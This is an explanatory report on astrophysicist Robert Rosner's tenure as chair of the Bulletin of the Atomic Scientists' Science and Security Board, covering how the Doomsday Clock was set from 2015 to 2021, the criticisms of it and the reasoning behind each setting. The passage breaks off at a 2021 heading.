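# Robert Rosner and the Setting of the Doomsday Clock, 2015 to 2021

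## What is the Science and Security Board, and what was Robert Rosner's part in it?

The Doomsday Clock is a picture of a clock face with its hands just short of midnight. Midnight stands for a human-made catastrophe that would end or wreck civilization, and the time left is an expert judgment of how close that catastrophe is. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a nonprofit publisher with offices at the University of Chicago, announces the time every January. The January 2026 setting of 85 seconds to midnight is the closest so far.

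The Bulletin's Science and Security Board, a panel of fifteen to twenty scientists and policy specialists, chooses the Clock's time. Robert Rosner, an astrophysicist at the University of Chicago, was leading the board by early 2015 and continued until about 2021, at first with a co-chair, Lynn Eden of Stanford University, and then alone. During that period the Clock moved from three minutes to 100 seconds before midnight.

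### The Bulletin and its Clock

Chicago scientists who had worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American program that built the atomic bomb, started the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945. They felt they "could not remain aloof to the consequences of their work," a phrase the organization still repeats. Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's executive director, recalled in its *It is two and a half minutes to midnight* (2017) that the publication began as a six-page black-and-white newsletter. That document credits only the Chicago scientists with the founding, but the Bulletin's *This is your COVID wake-up call* (2021) adds Albert Einstein.

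In 1947 the newsletter became a magazine, and Hyman Goldsmith, one of the editors, asked the painter Martyl Langsdorf to design a cover. Her husband, Alexander, was a Manhattan Project physicist and one of the Bulletin's founders. She first considered using the symbol for uranium, then drew a clock instead, with the minute hand at seven minutes to midnight. The hand moved to three minutes in 1949, after the first Soviet nuclear test, and to two in 1953, when both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs. The furthest it has been from midnight is 17 minutes, in 1991, as the Cold War ended.

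Eugene Rabinowitch, a biophysicist who co-founded the Bulletin and edited it for many years, set the Clock alone for its first quarter-century, until his death in 1973, according to De George, who profiled Bronson for the *Penn Gazette*. A board then took over. This was presumably the Bulletin's Board of Directors, which had existed since 1945, until a vote in 2008 split it into the Science and Security Board and a separate Governing Board.

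Money was a large part of the reason for the split. Kennette Benedict, who ran the Bulletin from October 2005 until Bronson succeeded her in 2015, described its finances to John Mecklin (2025) in *The recent past and foreseeable future of the Bulletin*. Soon after she arrived, she could not see how to make the next month's payroll, so she phoned ten friends and acquaintances to raise about $30,000 in a week. She concluded that the organization needed one board to look after its finances and communications, and another to advise on editorial content and decide about the Clock. Benedict said the change helped the Bulletin's finances "enormously" and deepened its scientific authority, though she was judging her own reform and speaking to an editor she had appointed. The change did mean that, since 2008, the people who set the Clock have not also had to keep the Bulletin solvent.

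### What the board does and who sat on it

Setting the Clock is the first of six formal duties on the Bulletin's page about the board, *Science and Security Board*, from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Members also

- represent the Bulletin at public events and in the media, in coordination with its chief executive;
- serve as the magazine's editorial advisory board;
- advise the staff on articles and programs;
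- track man-made existential threats, meaning dangers to the whole of humanity or to modern civilization, and advise the Governing Board and the chief executive about them;
- find new experts, both to write for the Bulletin and to join the board itself.

Advisers to any serious journal do most of these things. The last item is more important than it looks, because it lets the people who set the Clock help choose who will set it next.

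The members' expertise is described in biographies the Bulletin printed with its Clock statement, the document it publishes each January in the board's name to give the new time and the reasons for it. In January 2017 there were fourteen regular members. Five worked on climate, including Susan Solomon of MIT, who had helped explain the hole in the Antarctic ozone layer; Raymond Pierrehumbert of Oxford; and David Titley, a retired rear admiral who had started the US Navy's task force on climate change. Another five worked mainly on nuclear weapons, nuclear materials or international security. Among them, Eden had written a prize-winning book about how organizations understood, or failed to understand, the damage nuclear weapons do. Rod Ewing studied nuclear waste, Ramamurti Rajaraman studied the production of bomb material in India and Pakistan, and Sharon Squassoni had spent three decades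 working on nonproliferation, much of it in the US government.

The remaining four were Herb Lin (cyber operations), Suzet McKinney (public health emergencies), Jennifer Sims (intelligence), and Rosner. The board addresses itself to the "leaders and citizens of the world," but only two of the fourteen members, Pierrehumbert and Rajaraman, had posts at universities outside the United States.

Three more people joined in March 2017: Daniel Holz, a Chicago physicist on the team that first detected gravitational waves; Elizabeth Kolbert, who writes about climate for *The New Yorker*; and Jon Wolfsthal, who had handled arms control in the Obama White House. Rosner defended adding a journalist and a former official to a board of scientists in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Meet our new board members* (2017), where he called both scientific knowledge and "the ability to analyze policy and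 cultural ramifications" essential to any discussion of technological progress. By January 2018 the board had seventeen regular members, including these three. None of the members' biographies from 2017 or 2018 gives artificial intelligence as their field.

### Robert Rosner

Rosner was born in Garmisch-Partenkirchen, Germany, in 1947 and studied at Harvard. He has taught at the University of Chicago since 1987. He mostly studies the physics of plasmas and fluids in space, such as how hot, electrically conducting gas behaves in the magnetic fields of the sun and other stars. He has also worked on modeling combustion and on matter at very high energy densities.

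He came to public policy through energy. He was chief scientist of Argonne National Laboratory, a large US government research center outside Chicago, from 2002 to 2005, and its director from 2005 to 2009. In 2011 he co-founded the university's energy policy institute, according to *Robert Rosner*, a short biography from the university's Pearson Institute. His policy work covered the future of nuclear power, electric transport, and the back end of the nuclear fuel cycle, which is the handling of fuel after it leaves a reactor. He and Steven Miller of Harvard, who sat on the Bulletin's board with him, also directed a project on the global nuclear future for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

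Rosner, a physicist from Chicago, came to nuclear questions mainly through reactors, while his co-chair, Eden, had spent her career as a scholar of weapons policy. They also wrote an analysis together, which the Bulletin's website lists under nuclear risk and nuclear weapons. When the Bulletin replaced them, it again chose a physicist, Holz, and a policy specialist, Squassoni.

### When he was chair

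Undated biographies are a poor guide here. The Pearson Institute's biography still lists Rosner as chair. Even the Bulletin could be slow to update its entries. In January 2017, it wrote that he had "recently" stepped down from Argonne, more than seven years after he left.

Dated notices are better evidence of when Rosner was co-chair. On 2 February 2015 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015) quoted him as co-chair when it announced Bronson's appointment. He had probably held the post for at least a few weeks by then. A religious magazine reprinted the January 2015 Clock statement as *Three Minutes and Counting*, by Eden, Rosner and colleagues. The statement's fifteen authors are in roughly alphabetical order, except that Rosner comes second, straight after Eden, where one would expect a co-chair. It is unclear how much earlier he might have started.

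Rosner was still co-chair when Sinclaire (2015) announced a new member that September, and he and Eden jointly welcomed the three newcomers on 27 March 2017. By 25 January 2018, the date of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is 2 minutes to midnight* (2018), he was sole chair and Eden had stayed on as an ordinary member. The change therefore happened in the ten months between, and the Bulletin did not explain it in the new statement.

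The other end of his tenure is harder to date. Rosner was chair in June 2018, when he welcomed a new colleague in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Steve Fetter joins the Science and Security Board* (2018). He was also chair in July 2019, when the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) announced the return of the climate scholar Robert Socolow. The Bulletin's *Welcoming new board members* identifies him as chair on 16 October 2019.

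It is unclear whether Rosner still chaired the board in early 2021. He and McKinney unveiled that year's Clock time on 27 January, and the photo caption in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' press release *THIS IS YOUR COVID-19 WAKE-UP CALL* (2021) describes them both as members of the board. The caption may have left out his title because it covers two people. But the release also quotes the Bulletin's chief executive, its executive chair and three members of the board, without quoting a chair of the board.

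The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *At doom's doorstep* (2022), dated 20 January 2022, lists Squassoni and Holz as co-chairs. Rosner remained a member for some months after that. Spinazze (2022) reported on 1 December 2022 that Rosner, Eden, Ewing and Sivan Kartha had finished their terms. Holz later became sole chair. The dates "2015 to 2021" for Rosner's chairmanship are therefore approximate. He was chair by 2 February 2015 and had given up the post by 20 January 2022, and the last firm date on which he held it is in October 2019.

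### The chair and the Bulletin's other leaders

The board's six duties belong to the board as a whole, and none gives the chair a larger say than any other member over the time on the Clock. The only formal privilege on record is the seat on the Governing Board that Holz holds as chair. Rosner may well have had the same seat.

Most of the evidence of Rosner's work in the role comes from his public duties. He spoke for the board when people joined it, and he took part in the January ceremony. Good Morning America (2021) ran a photograph of him moving the minute hand to two minutes to midnight. His welcoming remarks were courtesies that reveal little about how he ran a meeting, but they give some idea of what he valued in a colleague. In 2015 he praised Bronson for her grasp of energy questions, from Canadian tar sands to American nuclear plants competing with cheap gas, and called her "solidly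 fact-based."

Bronson ran the organization. She arrived as executive director and publisher in late February 2015, a few weeks after the Clock had moved to three minutes to midnight, and by January 2018 she was president and chief executive. She was responsible for publishing, events and public communications, including the announcements about the Clock. She was not on the board's list of members in 2017, but the 2018 list included her *ex officio*, meaning because of her job. She also guided the board's discussion when it met to set the time, which the chair might have been expected to do. Alexandra Bell has since succeeded her as president and chief executive (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026).

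John Mecklin, editor in chief from 2014, was responsible for the text. The title page of the Clock statements lists him as editor, and Bronson thanked him in 2018 for allowing a large group of experts "to speak with one voice." The magazine has also changed editors since then. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What's new at the Bulletin* includes an announcement welcoming Sharon Weinberger as editor-in-chief.

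The Board of Sponsors is separate from the Science and Security Board and has its own chair. Einstein founded it in 1948, with J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, as its first chair, according to ASU News, the news service of Arizona State University. Its members are eminent scientists, many of them Nobel laureates, and the Science and Security Board consults them before it decides. The number of laureates fell from 17 in early 2015 to 15 in 2017 and 13 in 2021. Lawrence Krauss, a theoretical physicist at Arizona State, chaired the sponsors in January 2017 and January 2018 and sat with Rosner's board *ex officio*. William Perry, a former US secretary of defense, followed him. By July 2024 the chair was Siegfried Hecker (Starkey, 2024).

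Rosner's title is most easily confused with Jerry Brown's. Brown, who finished his fourth term as governor of California in 2019, became executive chair of the Bulletin as a whole, which is a different post from chair of the board. He spoke as executive chair when the Clock stayed at 100 seconds in January 2021. The board's web page lists him among the members as "Executive Chair," a few entries above Holz, who is "Chair." The Bulletin's annual report for 2020, *75 years and counting*, opens with letters from the executive chair, the chief executive and the editor in chief, but has none from the chair of the board that sets the Clock.

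## How does the board arrive at a time for the Clock?

The board's members discuss the time until they agree on it. Most public information about these discussions comes from Bronson, who guided them, and from Robert Latiff, a retired Air Force major general on the board. Rosner seems never to have described them in public. In an early 2016 interview with the Chicago Maroon, the university's student newspaper, he said that three minutes to midnight meant "it's not a great time," but he did not explain how the board had chosen it.

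### From June to January

As of 2018, the board met in June and November and moved the Clock in January if it saw a need, according to CNN's *Running the 'Doomsday Clock' is a full-time job. Really*. The June meeting was probably for taking stock, since Bronson's foreword to *A new abnormal*, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' January 2019 Clock statement, places the "first set of Doomsday Clock discussions" in the fall.

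The November meeting was also a gathering for the Bulletin's supporters. *Panic Time* (Kim, 2020) describes the 2019 meeting, when a few hundred people came to the University Club in downtown Chicago. They had lunch, attended three sets of workshops led by scientists and policy specialists, and finished with a plenary session and a banquet. Robert Socolow, a member of the board, told the audience that he was "still going back and forth on nuclear energy" because of its connection to nuclear weapons. The article does not describe the board choosing a time. Latiff told De George that the choice takes days of conversation, so most of that conversation presumably happened in other sessions.

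In a December 2019 interview with Taylor (2020), published in *100 seconds to midnight*, Bronson described who attends the meeting. Three teams of Bulletin experts take part, covering nuclear risk, climate and disruptive technologies (the board's term for fields such as AI, biotechnology and cyber operations). Members of the Board of Sponsors join in person, by video or by phone. The Governing Board also attends in person but has no vote on the time.

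"Consulting" the sponsors therefore seems to mean including them in the discussion rather than asking them to approve a finished decision. Before the January 2019 setting, their chair, William Perry, and the Bulletin's executive chair, Jerry Brown, gave their views, and Bronson credited them with making the discussion livelier. Neither she nor Latiff said that the sponsors could overrule the board.

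After the meeting, Mecklin had to turn the discussion into a single document, a task Bronson called "no easy feat" in 2019. Kim described the 2020 statement as "authored by Mecklin." Mecklin's role is a good reason not to attribute a striking phrase in a Clock statement to Rosner, or to any other member, without separate evidence.

The text of the statement could still change after November. Kim's summary of the January 2020 statement includes the American killing of a senior Iranian commander on 3 January, less than three weeks before the announcement. It is unclear whether the board also reconsidered the Clock's time.

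Bronson and her staff flew to Washington each January for a livestreamed press conference. In 2017, more than 1.5 million people watched on CNN's livestream alone, she said in The A.V. Club's *The people behind the Doomsday Clock explain why we're so close*. Shortly after the 2019 announcement, Bronson, Brown and Perry met Nancy Pelosi and Chuck Schumer, the senior Democrats in Congress, to lobby for arms control and science-based climate policy.

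The January date is a custom, and the board can depart from it. Bronson told The Walrus in 2022, for *The Doomsday Clock*, that the Bulletin reserves the right to move the Clock at any point. She said it chose not to when Russia invaded Ukraine that February because the board had already taken the rising tension into account.

### What the members have to decide

Bronson opened the discussion with two questions. Is humanity safer or at greater risk than it was last year? And is it safer or at greater risk than in all the other years since the Clock began? She worded the questions nearly the same way to CNN in 2018, to Taylor in 2019 and on a University of Chicago podcast in 2020.

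Members can decide which way to move the hand by comparing the present with last year. To decide where it should stop, they also have to rank the present against years such as 1953 or 1991. In a 2021 interview that reappeared in Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock* (2026), Bronson acknowledged that the Bulletin asks these specialists to do something "very, very uncomfortable," which is to drop all nuance and say whether things are better, worse or the same. An expert on one danger may know very little about another, so the Bulletin puts them all in a room to argue. Bronson mentioned no fixed weights for the different dangers.

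Individual members do have working rules. Socolow explained his at a Georgetown University event in January 2024, according to the student newspaper The Hoya. Carbon dioxide builds up every year, so the board could call the world more dangerous every year, but he tends to treat that as "background." He looks instead at the world's capacity to deal with the problem, "because that can go up or down." Rosner made a related point to the Maroon, saying the founders feared that people had mastered the bomb technically but not politically or socially.

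After making these comparisons, members also consider what they want to tell the public. Bronson said on the podcast that they ask "what time best conveys the message," and she told Taylor much the same. The time they choose is therefore partly an assessment and partly a message, and an outsider cannot separate the two.

Latiff described the decision as a consensus, first on whether to change the time, then on the direction and distance. Bronson's comment that the Governing Board does not vote could imply that the Science and Security Board does, but neither Latiff nor Bronson described a count of votes or explained what would happen if members could not agree.

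Latiff recalled some resistance in the room before the move to 100 seconds, with some people asking, "Do you guys really understand what we're doing here?" The board debated the pros and cons for a while and went ahead. The Clock statement gives one time and one argument, with no minority opinion, so it doesn't show who had doubts or whether Rosner ever preferred a different setting.

### Why the time is not a calculation or a probability

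"There is not some computer somewhere" that takes in facts and produces a time, Bronson said on the podcast. It is a judgment.

In 2015 the Bulletin opened a Doomsday Dashboard, a public set of indicators for the dangers the board follows. These can inform the board's discussion and let readers check some of the facts behind it. But neither Bronson nor Latiff mentioned the Dashboard when explaining how the board decides, and it would be hard to set the Clock by its indicators. The number of nuclear warheads has fallen steeply since the 1980s, while the Clock has moved much closer to midnight since 1991. When Taylor raised this with Bronson, she answered that states were investing in new warheads and delivery systems and leaving arms control treaties without replacing them. Carbon dioxide, by contrast, kept rising in 2010, when the board moved the Clock away from midnight, from five minutes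 to six.

The time is not a probability either, although the Bulletin has not always been careful about this. Bronson told Esquire that the Clock "represents the likelihood of a man-made global catastrophe." A probability needs a defined event and a period in which it might happen, and the Clock has neither. On the podcast she said midnight was easy to define when it meant a nuclear exchange, which would be over in minutes. Midnight for the climate is a tipping point whose effects people might not feel for decades.

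The scale also doesn't measure odds. In 1991 the Clock stood at 17 minutes, or 1,020 seconds, and in 2020 it stood at 100 seconds. Nobody on the board has claimed that this means catastrophe became ten times as likely. It is safest to read a setting as a ranking of how bad the board thinks that year is compared with others.

### The critics and the board's answers

In early 2020, two board members, Jon Wolfsthal and Sharon Squassoni, defended the Clock in *The Method (or Madness) of Counting the Seconds to Doomsday*, a debate recorded by War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defense and foreign policy. They faced Miles Pomper, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, and Benjamin Friedman, of the think tank Defense Priorities. The host had prompted the debate by remarking on Twitter that he didn't think the Clock added much value. He also moderated it, and admitted that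 he was biased. The critics work on nuclear weapons and defense policy, so the board cannot attribute all the skepticism to ignorance of the subject.

The most basic complaint is that the time is subjective. Bronson conceded this but said that the people making the judgment work on these dangers all year. Her defense is reasonable, since nobody has a tested model of civilizational collapse and an informed judgment is better than an uninformed one. But if the time depends on who sits on the board, it matters a good deal that most members are American and that they help find their own successors.

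According to Vaidyanathan (2022), in *Some disagree that it is 100 seconds to midnight*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker considers a clock misleading because there is no set time by which a nuclear explosion must happen. A real clock reaches midnight whatever anyone does. Pinker also called the Clock a "dread-generating device." Bronson replied that Pinker should familiarize himself with the "painstaking and serious process" behind the time.

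Vaidyanathan pointed out a weakness in that reply in an essay published in the Bulletin itself. She was a research assistant to Scott Sagan, a member of the board, and coached a team of Stanford undergraduates preparing a case about the Clock for an ethics competition. The students each spent several hours in the Bulletin's archives but still could not work out how the process produced a time. They accepted that the board had thought carefully about the state of the world, but their captain, Sarah Yribarren, suspected that it had then just attached a number to "the general vibe." Yribarren wanted a codebook showing how events translate into seconds.

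A codebook would probably make things worse. The board has no evidence that the end of a treaty is worth, say, 15 seconds, and writing down such a rule would only make a guess look like a measurement. An easier way for the board to be more open would be to publish the range of times its members favored before they agreed. This would show how firm the consensus was without implying that anyone had calculated the time.

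Bronson told Esquire that she hears both from people who complain that the Bulletin is scaring their children and from people who are grateful that someone has acknowledged their worries. She argued that the purpose is to get people involved, but her anecdotes don't show whether the Clock does that. Vaidyanathan pointed out that frightening images can also leave people feeling helpless, and urged the Bulletin to study how the Clock affects its audience.

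The charge of false precision became harder to avoid once the board started using seconds. A Bulletin representative had already given the best answer in 2018, in The New Republic's *What Even Is The Doomsday Clock?*, saying that people should not read anything into the difference between two minutes and two minutes ten seconds. The representative said that the direction and the comparison with earlier settings matter, and that the steps get smaller because the "real estate is shrinking" and people want some to be left.

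The moves of the Rosner years fit this rather well. The board took off half a minute in 2017, another half minute in 2018 and 20 seconds in 2020, which were a sixth, a fifth and a sixth of the time remaining, so the three moves were proportionally about the same size. There is no sign that the board planned this. Bronson said on the podcast that in 2020 members "really went back and forth" between 10 seconds and 20, and that the change seemed too important for only 10. The official reason for switching to seconds, given in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *IT IS NOW 100 SECONDS TO MIDNIGHT* (2020), was "to underscore the need for action." The seconds were therefore meant for emphasis, though it is understandable that readers take them as a sign of precision.

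The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is an awkward case for the Clock, which stayed at seven minutes to midnight throughout. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, and President Kennedy later put the odds of all-out war at "somewhere between one out of three, and even," as UnHerd recalled when it discussed the 100-second setting. The Clock next moved in 1963, away from midnight, after a treaty banned nuclear tests above ground. ClearanceJobs, a careers site for people with security clearances, concluded that the Clock's "utility falls apart" in this case.

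The Clock did not move during the Cuban missile crisis partly because the crisis lasted only thirteen days, and a symbol reset once a year or less can only describe longer-lasting conditions. Eugene Rabinowitch was also setting the Clock alone then, so the episode is poor evidence of how the present board works. However, the board still uses his settings when it compares the present with all earlier years. Because the Clock was not reset for the worst days of 1962, "closest ever" means only that the hand has never been closer to midnight.

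At the Georgetown event in 2024, Wolfsthal argued that the world had become "a less manageable situation" than in 1962, with several conflicts at once and warning systems that might give leaders false data at high speed. He said things moved more slowly when it was just Kennedy and Khrushchev picking up the phone. In fact they had no direct line, and the hours it took to exchange messages were one of the dangers of the crisis. His point about simultaneous conflicts is stronger, but it supports the claim that today's dangers are harder to control, not that war is more likely now than it was during the two weeks of the crisis.

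### The procedure in 2025 and 2026

The formal arrangement has hardly changed. In both *Closer than ever* (2025) and *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists says that the Science and Security Board sets the time each year in consultation with the Board of Sponsors. Mecklin edited both statements, which came out in late January. The sponsors included nine Nobel laureates in 2025 and eight in 2026, about half as many as in 2019.

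The steps have become much smaller. In January 2025 the board moved the Clock by one second, from 90 to 89 seconds to midnight, and explained in a text that appears in The Trebuchet's *Bulletin of Atomic Scientists* that even this was a sign of "extreme danger." That is consistent with the 2018 advice to look only at the direction. It also means that the public learns little more from a one-second move than from the word "worse." The board took off another four seconds in 2026.

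The people involved have changed more than the rules. Bronson no longer runs the Bulletin, and it is unclear whether her successor, Alexandra Bell, now puts the questions to the board. Sharon Weinberger is editor-in-chief, so the next statement may also have a new editor. Rosner now sits on the Board of Sponsors, according to the University of Chicago's *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026), which makes him one of the people the board consults.

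## Why did the Clock stand where it did from 2015 to 2021, and what did Rosner say about it?

The board set the Clock at three minutes to midnight in January 2015, then moved it closer in three of the next six years and left it unchanged in the others.

| January announcement | Seconds to midnight |
|---|---|
| 2015 and 2016 | 180 |
| 2017 | 150 |
| 2018 and 2019 | 120 |
| 2020 and 2021 | 100 |

Worsening dangers were only part of the reason for the Clock's setting. From 2017 the board also wrote increasingly about how badly governments were managing those dangers, and in 2020 it gave that as its main reason for moving the Clock.

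### 2015 to 2017: three minutes, then two and a half

The January 2015 announcement moved the hand from five minutes to midnight to three. It stayed there a year later, even though governments had since concluded the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris climate agreement. In its 2017 statement for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the board wrote that it had given the same warning both times, that leaders were acting too slowly and on too small a scale against climate change and nuclear war. Rosner used a milder phrase in early 2016, "not a great time."

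On 26 January 2017 the board moved the Clock 30 seconds closer to midnight. North Korea had tested two nuclear devices in 2016, the second about twice as powerful as the first, and had launched about two missiles a month. The United States and Russia, which owned more than 90 percent of the world's nuclear weapons, were modernizing them and holding no serious talks about limits. The board found the outlook on climate change slightly more encouraging, because the Paris Agreement had come into force and global emissions were flat. But at their November meeting in Marrakech, governments had shown little interest in deeper emissions cuts.

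The board had never before moved the Clock by less than a full minute. It said it chose half a minute because Donald Trump had been president for only six days and had had little time to take official action.

That explanation fits badly with an earlier passage in the same statement. The board wrote that it looks at long-term trends, and that one person's statements "have not historically influenced the board's decision," particularly if that person is not yet in office. It then discussed Trump's statements at some length. He had talked about expanding the American arsenal, suggested that South Korea and Japan get nuclear weapons, and dismissed the conclusions of intelligence experts. Two of his cabinet-level nominees disputed basic climate science. The board concluded that his words and choices had "already made a bad international security situation worse."

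The board tried to connect the two passages by saying that public confidence in democratic institutions affects its decision, and that the American election campaign had damaged that confidence. This is a reason for moving the hand, but it doesn't explain why the hand moved only 30 seconds, since Trump's few days in office would be irrelevant if his words had played no part.

Krauss and Rosner (2018) later gave a plainer account in *We’re as Close to Doomsday Today as we Were during the Cold War*, writing that the 2017 move came "in part because of destabilizing comments from America's new commander in chief." The article borrows heavily from the board's own text, so it is not entirely Rosner's own account, but this sentence is good evidence of how he understood the decision.

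The board also had a better defense, because an American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent, which makes the president's judgment part of the nuclear risk. In 2021, after the assault on the US Capitol, the board did raise the problem of leaders with sole control over nuclear weapons.

### 2018: North Korea and the return to 1953

Bronson said at the announcement of the next decision that nuclear weapons "took center stage" in it, according to *World Advances Closer to “Doomsday” Second Year in a Row* (2018) from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. In September 2017 North Korea tested what experts judged to be a true two-stage hydrogen bomb. In November it tested the Hwasong-15, a missile with an estimated range of more than 8,000 kilometers. China and Russia proposed that North Korea freeze its tests in exchange for a freeze on American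 military exercises, but nobody secured even a temporary halt. Trump and Kim Jong Un traded threats, and in its 2018 statement for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the board warned that such language made war by accident or miscalculation more likely.

Relations between the United States and Russia were a second concern. Each accused the other of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of medium-range missiles, and for the first time in many years they were holding no arms control negotiations. The board feared that if the INF Treaty collapsed, it would be much harder to extend New START, the treaty that limits the two countries' deployed long-range weapons. On climate, emissions had started rising again and the Trump administration had announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, although other countries stayed in.

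The board said that these dangers, along with the use of information technology to disrupt democracies, would have been enough to justify moving the Clock. It also cited a "breakdown in the international order." Washington had stepped back from its usual leading role, and neither its allies nor its adversaries could tell which of its statements to believe.

The new time, two minutes to midnight, matched the setting of 1953, but for rather different reasons. The board quoted Rabinowitch, who had written that year that the time was near when each major nation could destroy the cities of any other at will. He was describing a power that the United States and the Soviet Union were about to acquire. By 2018 they had held it for decades, but a much smaller state was now acquiring some of it, and the large ones had stopped negotiating.

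When an audience member asked whether the world was really as dangerous as at the height of the Cold War, the Bulletin's experts answered that different periods are hard to compare and that the movement of the Clock is what matters. That answer is sensible, but it weakens the main claim in the board's statement, that the world was "as dangerous as it has been since World War II," because that claim compares periods.

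Rosner moved the minute hand at the ceremony. UChicago News (2018) also quoted him, as chair, hoping that people would interpret the new setting "exactly as it is meant—as an urgent warning of global danger." His whole quotation comes from the Clock statement, with "We hope" in place of "The Science and Security Board hopes."

Rosner's article with Krauss, who then chaired the Board of Sponsors, appeared in The Washington Post on the day of the announcement. In the version titled *The Doomsday Clock just moved* (Krauss and Rosner, 2018), the two chairs write "we are moving the clock forward." A later reprint changed "we" to "the Chicago-based group." Much of the article repeats the statement almost word for word, including the passages on North Korea, Russia, the Paris Agreement and America's retreat from leadership.

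The board's statement opens by blaming "world leaders," whereas Krauss and Rosner blame "President Trump and other world leaders." They are more cautious about North Korea, writing that its program "appeared to make" remarkable progress, where the board wrote that it "made" it. They mention cyberthreats to power grids and water supplies immediately after the nuclear dangers. The reprint also lacks the board's description of an administration "led by an undisciplined and disruptive president," though an editor may have cut it. Rosner was willing to sign the article, but it does not show which of the shared arguments began with him.

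### 2019: why no change was still bad news

The Clock stayed at two minutes in January 2019. Trump and Kim had met in Singapore in June 2018, and the threats of the previous year had largely stopped. But North Korea had taken no lasting step to limit its nuclear program, the United States had abandoned the Iran nuclear deal in May, and in October Trump had announced that he would withdraw from the INF Treaty. Carbon dioxide emissions, which had leveled off between 2013 and 2016, appeared to have risen for a second year.

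The board did not explain why these losses did not warrant another move. The calmer language over Korea may have offset some of them, since the Korean crisis was a major reason the hand moved forward in 2018.

In its 2019 statement for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the board asked readers to take the unchanged time "not as a sign of stability but as a stark warning." It called the situation the "new abnormal," a phrase members had begun using while preparing for their fall discussions. They meant that conditions as worrying as the worst of the Cold War had lasted two years and that people might come to accept them. They argued that a catastrophe became more likely the longer these conditions lasted.

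The board's warning about duration is arithmetically correct. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent every year, the chance of one happening within ten years is nearly 10 percent, even though the yearly risk never rises. These figures are an illustration, not the board's. A hand that shows how bad conditions are this year should stay still throughout those ten years, so the board had to put the warning into words.

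Rosner's remarks that year are his fullest on record. The research blog beSpacific reposted a list of speakers for the 24 January news conference at the National Press Club in Washington, and it included Rosner as chair of the board. Chow and Burke (2019), for NBC News, quoted him calling the new abnormal "a disturbing reality in which things are not getting better." He added that "we appear to be normalizing" a world in which nobody deals effectively with the risks of nuclear war and climate change. This time he was not just reading out the board's written explanation of the setting, though it makes a similar point.

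The other speakers mostly covered their own fields. In WTTW News' *Doomsday Clock Remains 2 Minutes to Midnight* (2019), Squassoni talks about arms control, Solomon about emissions and Lin about information warfare. Rosner also mentioned information warfare, saying it made the other risks harder to understand and act on. His job seems to have been to explain how the risks were related.

William Perry, the new chair of the sponsors, made the comparison with 1953 from memory. He agreed there were "important differences" and said he did not expect a Russian attack. He thought the danger, then and now, was that governments would blunder into a nuclear war. That claim is more careful and easier to defend than the claim that the two years were alike.

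### 2020: the same threats with weaker controls

On 23 January 2020 the board moved the Clock to 100 seconds and declared the world more dangerous than it had ever been, even at the height of the Cold War. The full statement is in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Annual Report 2019*. The board admitted that this was "a profound assertion that demands serious explanation," because the United States and the Soviet Union once had tens of thousands more nuclear weapons than the United States and Russia have now. Its explanation has four steps:

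1. In 2018 and 2019 the Clock already stood at two minutes, level with 1953, its worst setting of the Cold War.
2. By January 2020 the technological threats facing the world were at least as dangerous as they had been in those two years.
3. Political leaders were meanwhile dismantling or undermining the treaties and institutions that had kept the threats under control, without a realistic effort to replace them.
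4. Equal or greater threats under weaker control add up to a greater risk, so the hand had to go past two minutes.

Plenty of evidence supported the third step. The INF Treaty had ended in 2019, and the United States and Russia had begun competing to build the missiles it had banned. The United States was hinting that it would not extend New START and might leave the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries inspect one another from the air. Iran was enriching more uranium in response to the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal. The United States had also formally begun to leave the Paris Agreement, and the countries at the UN climate conference in Madrid had barely agreed on anything. About 60 countries had promised to bring their net emissions to zero, but they produced only 11 percent of the world's emissions.

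A critic could accept all of this and still reject the conclusion, because the INF Treaty, New START and the Paris Agreement did not exist in 1953. Losing them moves the world back toward the conditions of that year but does not make it more dangerous than it was then. The board itself warned that an unregulated nuclear environment "could reproduce the intense arms race" of the early nuclear decades, which describes a return to an earlier danger rather than a greater one. New START was also still in force, and Russia wanted to extend it.

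The first step is also weak. The Bulletin's experts had said in 2018 that different periods are hard to compare, yet in 2020 the board took the old comparison as given and argued that the danger had risen from there. If two minutes was too close to midnight for 2018, 100 seconds may also be too close for 2020, even if the world did get worse in between.

A critic might also suspect double counting, because the board had already cited a breakdown in the international order when it moved the hand in 2018. The board could reply that the breakdown had worsened since then, and the end of the INF Treaty supports that. But readers can't tell how much of the 20 seconds was for new damage.

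The board's best answer is that the world had more to manage than in 1953. Nine countries had nuclear weapons in 2020, up from three in 1953. The board worried in particular that China might build its arsenal up to American and Russian levels, which would complicate calculations that two rivals had made about each other. Climate change had also become a second danger to civilization. These points make it plausible that the combined problem was harder to control than ever. But as with Wolfsthal's comparison with 1962, that doesn't make nuclear war more likely than it was in 1953.

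In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Annual Report 2020*, Bronson wrote that the skeptics' criticisms of the 100-second setting looked "seriously misplaced" after the pandemic. The pandemic supported the board's claim that governments were neglecting science and cooperation, but it is much weaker evidence that the world was closer to nuclear war than in 1953.

Rosner is hard to find in the public record of the 2020 announcement. Bronson moved the hands, and the press release from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quotes her, Jerry Brown, former UN secretary-general Ban Ki-moon and former Irish president Mary Robinson, but not Rosner. Ban and Robinson came from The Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded, which joined the announcement for the first time that year. Ban and Robinson also wrote the year's opinion piece, for CNN, with Brown and Perry, whereas two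 physicists had written the 2018 piece. Some members of the board answered questions from the public on Reddit, but the Bulletin's account doesn't name them.

### 2021: good news that was too new

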